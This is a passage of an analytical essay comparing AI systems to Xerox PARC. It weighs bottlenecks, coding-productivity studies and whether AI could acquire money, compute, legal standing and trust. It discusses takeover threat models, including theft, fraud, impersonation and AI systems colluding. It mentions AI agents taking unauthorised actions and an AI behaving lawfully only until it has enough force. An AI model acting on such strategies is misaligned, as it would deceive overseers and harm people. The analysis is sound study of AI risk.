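| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Making the AI faster soon stops helping in the first two rows, while giving it more of the work helps a great deal. If an AI does its share of a project 100 times faster, the project finishes more than ten times sooner when that share is 99% than when it is 80%.

Much of Karnofsky's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore about how close *f* can get to 1. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems do the research, earn the money and direct the people who move things around, so very little remains. Narayanan and Kapoor think the remainder is large and hard to reduce, since it includes testing things on real people and persuading organisations to change.

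The formula is also stricter than real life in some ways. It limits how fast one project can go, but a million copies of an AI system can work on a million projects at once. This could matter a lot, because Amodei thinks most of the big discoveries in biology don't depend on one another. The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas a clever planner can often avoid the slow step, as the laser printer's engineers did when they found ways to print a page without storing it in memory.

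### How much of AI's output reaches customers

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

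Software goes through several stages. A programmer writes lines of code, saves a batch of changes (a "commit"), and asks colleagues to review the batch (a "pull request"). Eventually the team publishes a numbered version for users, called a release. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, output rose much more at the early stages than at the late ones:

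| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits came with a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people's limited time to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and high for two brands of petrol.

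A simplified version with one stage shows what 0.25 means. If code and human effort have equal weight, then

Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Multiply the code by 2.8, leave the effort alone, and output goes up by 24%. With an infinite amount of code, it would go up by only 26%. (The equal weights are invented, and the paper's own model has several stages.)

The developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues try to rule this out by matching people on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same test on tools that don't use AI. Results in this field vary a lot, and they also mention a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower. Their sample leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

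They then looked at what happened to finished programs in four large app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any, and a growing share found almost no audience. Either the extra apps are poor, or people have no time to discover them. An app maker who can't reach customers has much the same problem as an inventor without a sales force.

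*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, found an even smaller effect. It used software trained to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions in the United States, and that this raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% is an average that includes people who hardly use AI, so it doesn't contradict the much larger gains among heavy users.

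AI companies use these tools more heavily than most. Axios reports that by January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. That doesn't necessarily make development ten times faster, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run. If programming took half of the time spent developing a model (an invented figure), and AI did 90% of the programming instantly, *f* would be 0.45 and development would go 1.8 times faster.

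Among businesses in general, the gains from AI are hard to find in profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultants McKinsey ran in May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% said AI had a significant effect and accounted for at least 5% of operating profit. Their companies tended to redesign work around AI instead of adding it to what they already did, much as the factory owners eventually did with electricity.

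Flat profits don't necessarily mean AI has created little value, since competition may have led firms to pass the savings on to customers. The survey also relies on people's beliefs about their own productivity, which can be badly wrong.

All of this evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present. It is much less informative about Karnofsky's scenario, because in every one of these studies people used AI as a tool and reviewed the results. If companies also let AI systems review code and decide on releases, the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues measured could ease considerably.

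### Which assets AI systems could get

Teece's theory suggests a more specific test, which is whether AI systems could rent, buy, build or take each thing they would need. PARC's researchers had ideas but depended on Xerox for nearly everything else.

| Asset | Rent or hire | Buy | Build | Take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Borrow it through a person or company | Does not apply | Earn it by working, trading or inventing | Steal it, until somebody traces it |
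| Computing | Easy in small amounts | Possible, but suppliers are short of chips and memory | Very slow, since it takes chip factories | Easier to hide on a small scale than a large one |
| Physical work | Hire people | Buy robots and factories | Design robots that people would at first have to make | Control other people's machines |
| Legal standing | Act through a person or company | Not for sale | Wait for governments to change the law | Fraud, or enough force to do without it |
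| Trust | Work under a trusted company's name | Partly, by acquiring a company | Slowly, with a good record | Impersonate someone, until people find out |

Karnofsky expects AI systems to earn as much as scientists, software engineers or financial traders. But 317 million such workers earning $100,000 a year would make about $32 trillion in total, roughly the size of the whole American economy. Employers don't have that much work to offer at that price, so pay would fall. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that the value of a task tends to drop once machines can do it, just as the price of using older AI models has already dropped.

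Any money the AI systems' ideas earned would also go to their owner, just as the rights to PARC researchers' inventions belonged to Xerox. Unlike the AI systems, though, those researchers could resign and start a company.

**Computing** is available to anyone with a credit card, and Karnofsky notes that customers don't have to rent it in person. Running hundreds of millions of copies of an AI system would be harder, since even Anthropic and Nvidia have had to sign long, expensive contracts with their suppliers. Karnofsky concedes that most of the world's servers might be in a few places that people could shut down, which is why the AI systems he describes would need some property of their own.

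Many people do physical work for strangers who pay them, so AI systems could get a lot done without robots by hiring people. But the work would go no faster than people and machines can move, and many factories aren't yet connected to AI. In a McKinsey survey reported in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents said their organisations were using AI agents on a large scale in IT, and 3% said so for manufacturing.

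**Legal standing** is the asset an AI system most clearly lacks, since it can't own a building or sue anyone in its own name. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could sign contracts and hold property for AI systems, or that people might be willing to deal with them directly. In either case, the AI can't go to court if its partner keeps the money. It also faces Arrow's problem of selling information, since a partner who has seen a valuable invention no longer needs the AI. Threats or the promise of more inventions might keep a partner honest, but they are weaker than a contract a court will enforce.

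Trust is slow to build, and IBM's reputation was very valuable to the companies that made software for its PC. An AI could build a track record faster than a person because its copies deal with millions of customers at once. It could lose customers' trust just as fast, because if one copy of a model steals, they have good reason to suspect every copy, even though they wouldn't conclude from one employee's theft that all the others steal.

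By this test, AI systems acting alone would be in a worse position than PARC, which Xerox wanted to succeed and funded for more than thirty years.

Karnofsky could accept nearly all of this, because in the scenario he thinks most likely, people hand these assets over to AI systems. Companies let AI systems run accounts, order supplies, operate robots and advise on important decisions, because companies that do this make more money. The AI systems behave well in the meantime. PARC's history doesn't show how this would go, because Xerox's competitors never put its researchers in charge of their factories.

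### Four differences between AI systems and PARC

PARC's researchers were good at building computers but bad at selling them. An AI that could do any remote job could also write the advertisements, negotiate with suppliers and manage the accounts. There is some evidence that AI helps with this kind of work. Tinkoff and colleagues found that companies were most likely to credit AI with extra revenue in marketing and sales.

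But AI's general skill at selling might not be enough, since Xerox's excellent salespeople sold few Stars. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI has to learn it separately in each place. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, has said that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish without supervision. This may change quickly, and it is the difference most likely to shrink as AI improves.

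AI systems could also use their inventions instead of selling them, as Hanson imagined with UberTool. A secret invention is much less likely to leak to rivals than one that is on sale. Companies already do this on a small scale. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it with AI. This matters more in a conflict, because AI systems could use a weapon they invented without having to sell it to anyone.

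One reason to doubt that AI systems could turn ideas into power is that most inventions are useful only to someone who already has other resources. A better way to make glass is no use without a glassworks. The main exceptions are inventions that improve software or make money in financial markets, which an AI could use with little more than a computer. But trading profits are limited by what other traders can lose, and those traders would have AI too. An inventor who sells nothing also gets no complaints or suggestions from users, which Hanson thought were the source of most small improvements.

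Speed might be the biggest difference. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leader had an AI that worked 100 times faster than a person, it could do 33 years of human work in that time, which is longer than Xerox ran PARC as its own laboratory.

Its rivals would have fast AI systems too, however, so they would also do decades of work in those months. The outside world would not speed up to match. Suppose a new drug takes four years of research and six years of trials. If an AI does the research 100 times faster, the drug still takes just over six years, so the whole process is only about 1.7 times faster. Speed would help most in work that needs only computers, such as writing software or looking for weaknesses in it.

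Finally, AI systems might ignore the law. Xerox complied when the Federal Trade Commission made it license its patents, and Apple gave up when it lost in court. Patents, licences and contracts matter in Teece's theory because companies obey them or pay for breaking them. An AI that did neither could copy protected inventions and skip clinical trials. This possibility is no longer purely hypothetical, because during 2026 AI agents took actions that the companies running them had not authorised.

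Even someone who doesn't fear prison has reasons to obey the law. A bank balance is useful only while the bank honours it, and a deed to a building only while a court will uphold it. If an AI were known to be stealing, people would stop trading with it and start looking for its computers. It would then need enough force to keep what it had, which takes much more than getting away with an unauthorised action for a while. Karnofsky replies that a sensible AI would obey the law until it had enough force. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

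### Whether AI systems would act together

Karnofsky's argument depends on AI systems cooperating with one another. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could prevail over the rest. He answers that this doesn't help if the AI systems share goals that differ from ours, because the contest is then between the total strength of AI and the total strength of humanity.

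That is correct, but it relies on the big assumption that AI systems would cooperate with one another. Bales says this depends on whether they can reason well enough to cooperate, whether people have anything to offer them, and whether they have better ways of making agreements with one another than with us. Human conspiracies often fail because a member gains by revealing them. Copies of a single model might predict and trust one another more easily, but they might also be built to report each other, and a company whose AI detected a rival's plot would have strong reason to disclose it. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions.

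If AI systems don't cooperate, their ideas are worth most to whoever already has the other assets. If ten AI systems offer much the same ideas to a single owner of factories, customers and legal rights, the owner can make them compete until they get almost nothing. This reverses the earlier bargaining example, in which one inventor with a strong patent made ten factory owners compete.

The owner in that position would be a person, a company or a government. Bales mentions that a group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, although his paper is about AI systems seizing power for themselves. Such a group would avoid several obstacles in the asset table. It could own property, sign contracts and give orders that people were used to obeying, and it would no longer need thousands of experts who might refuse to help.
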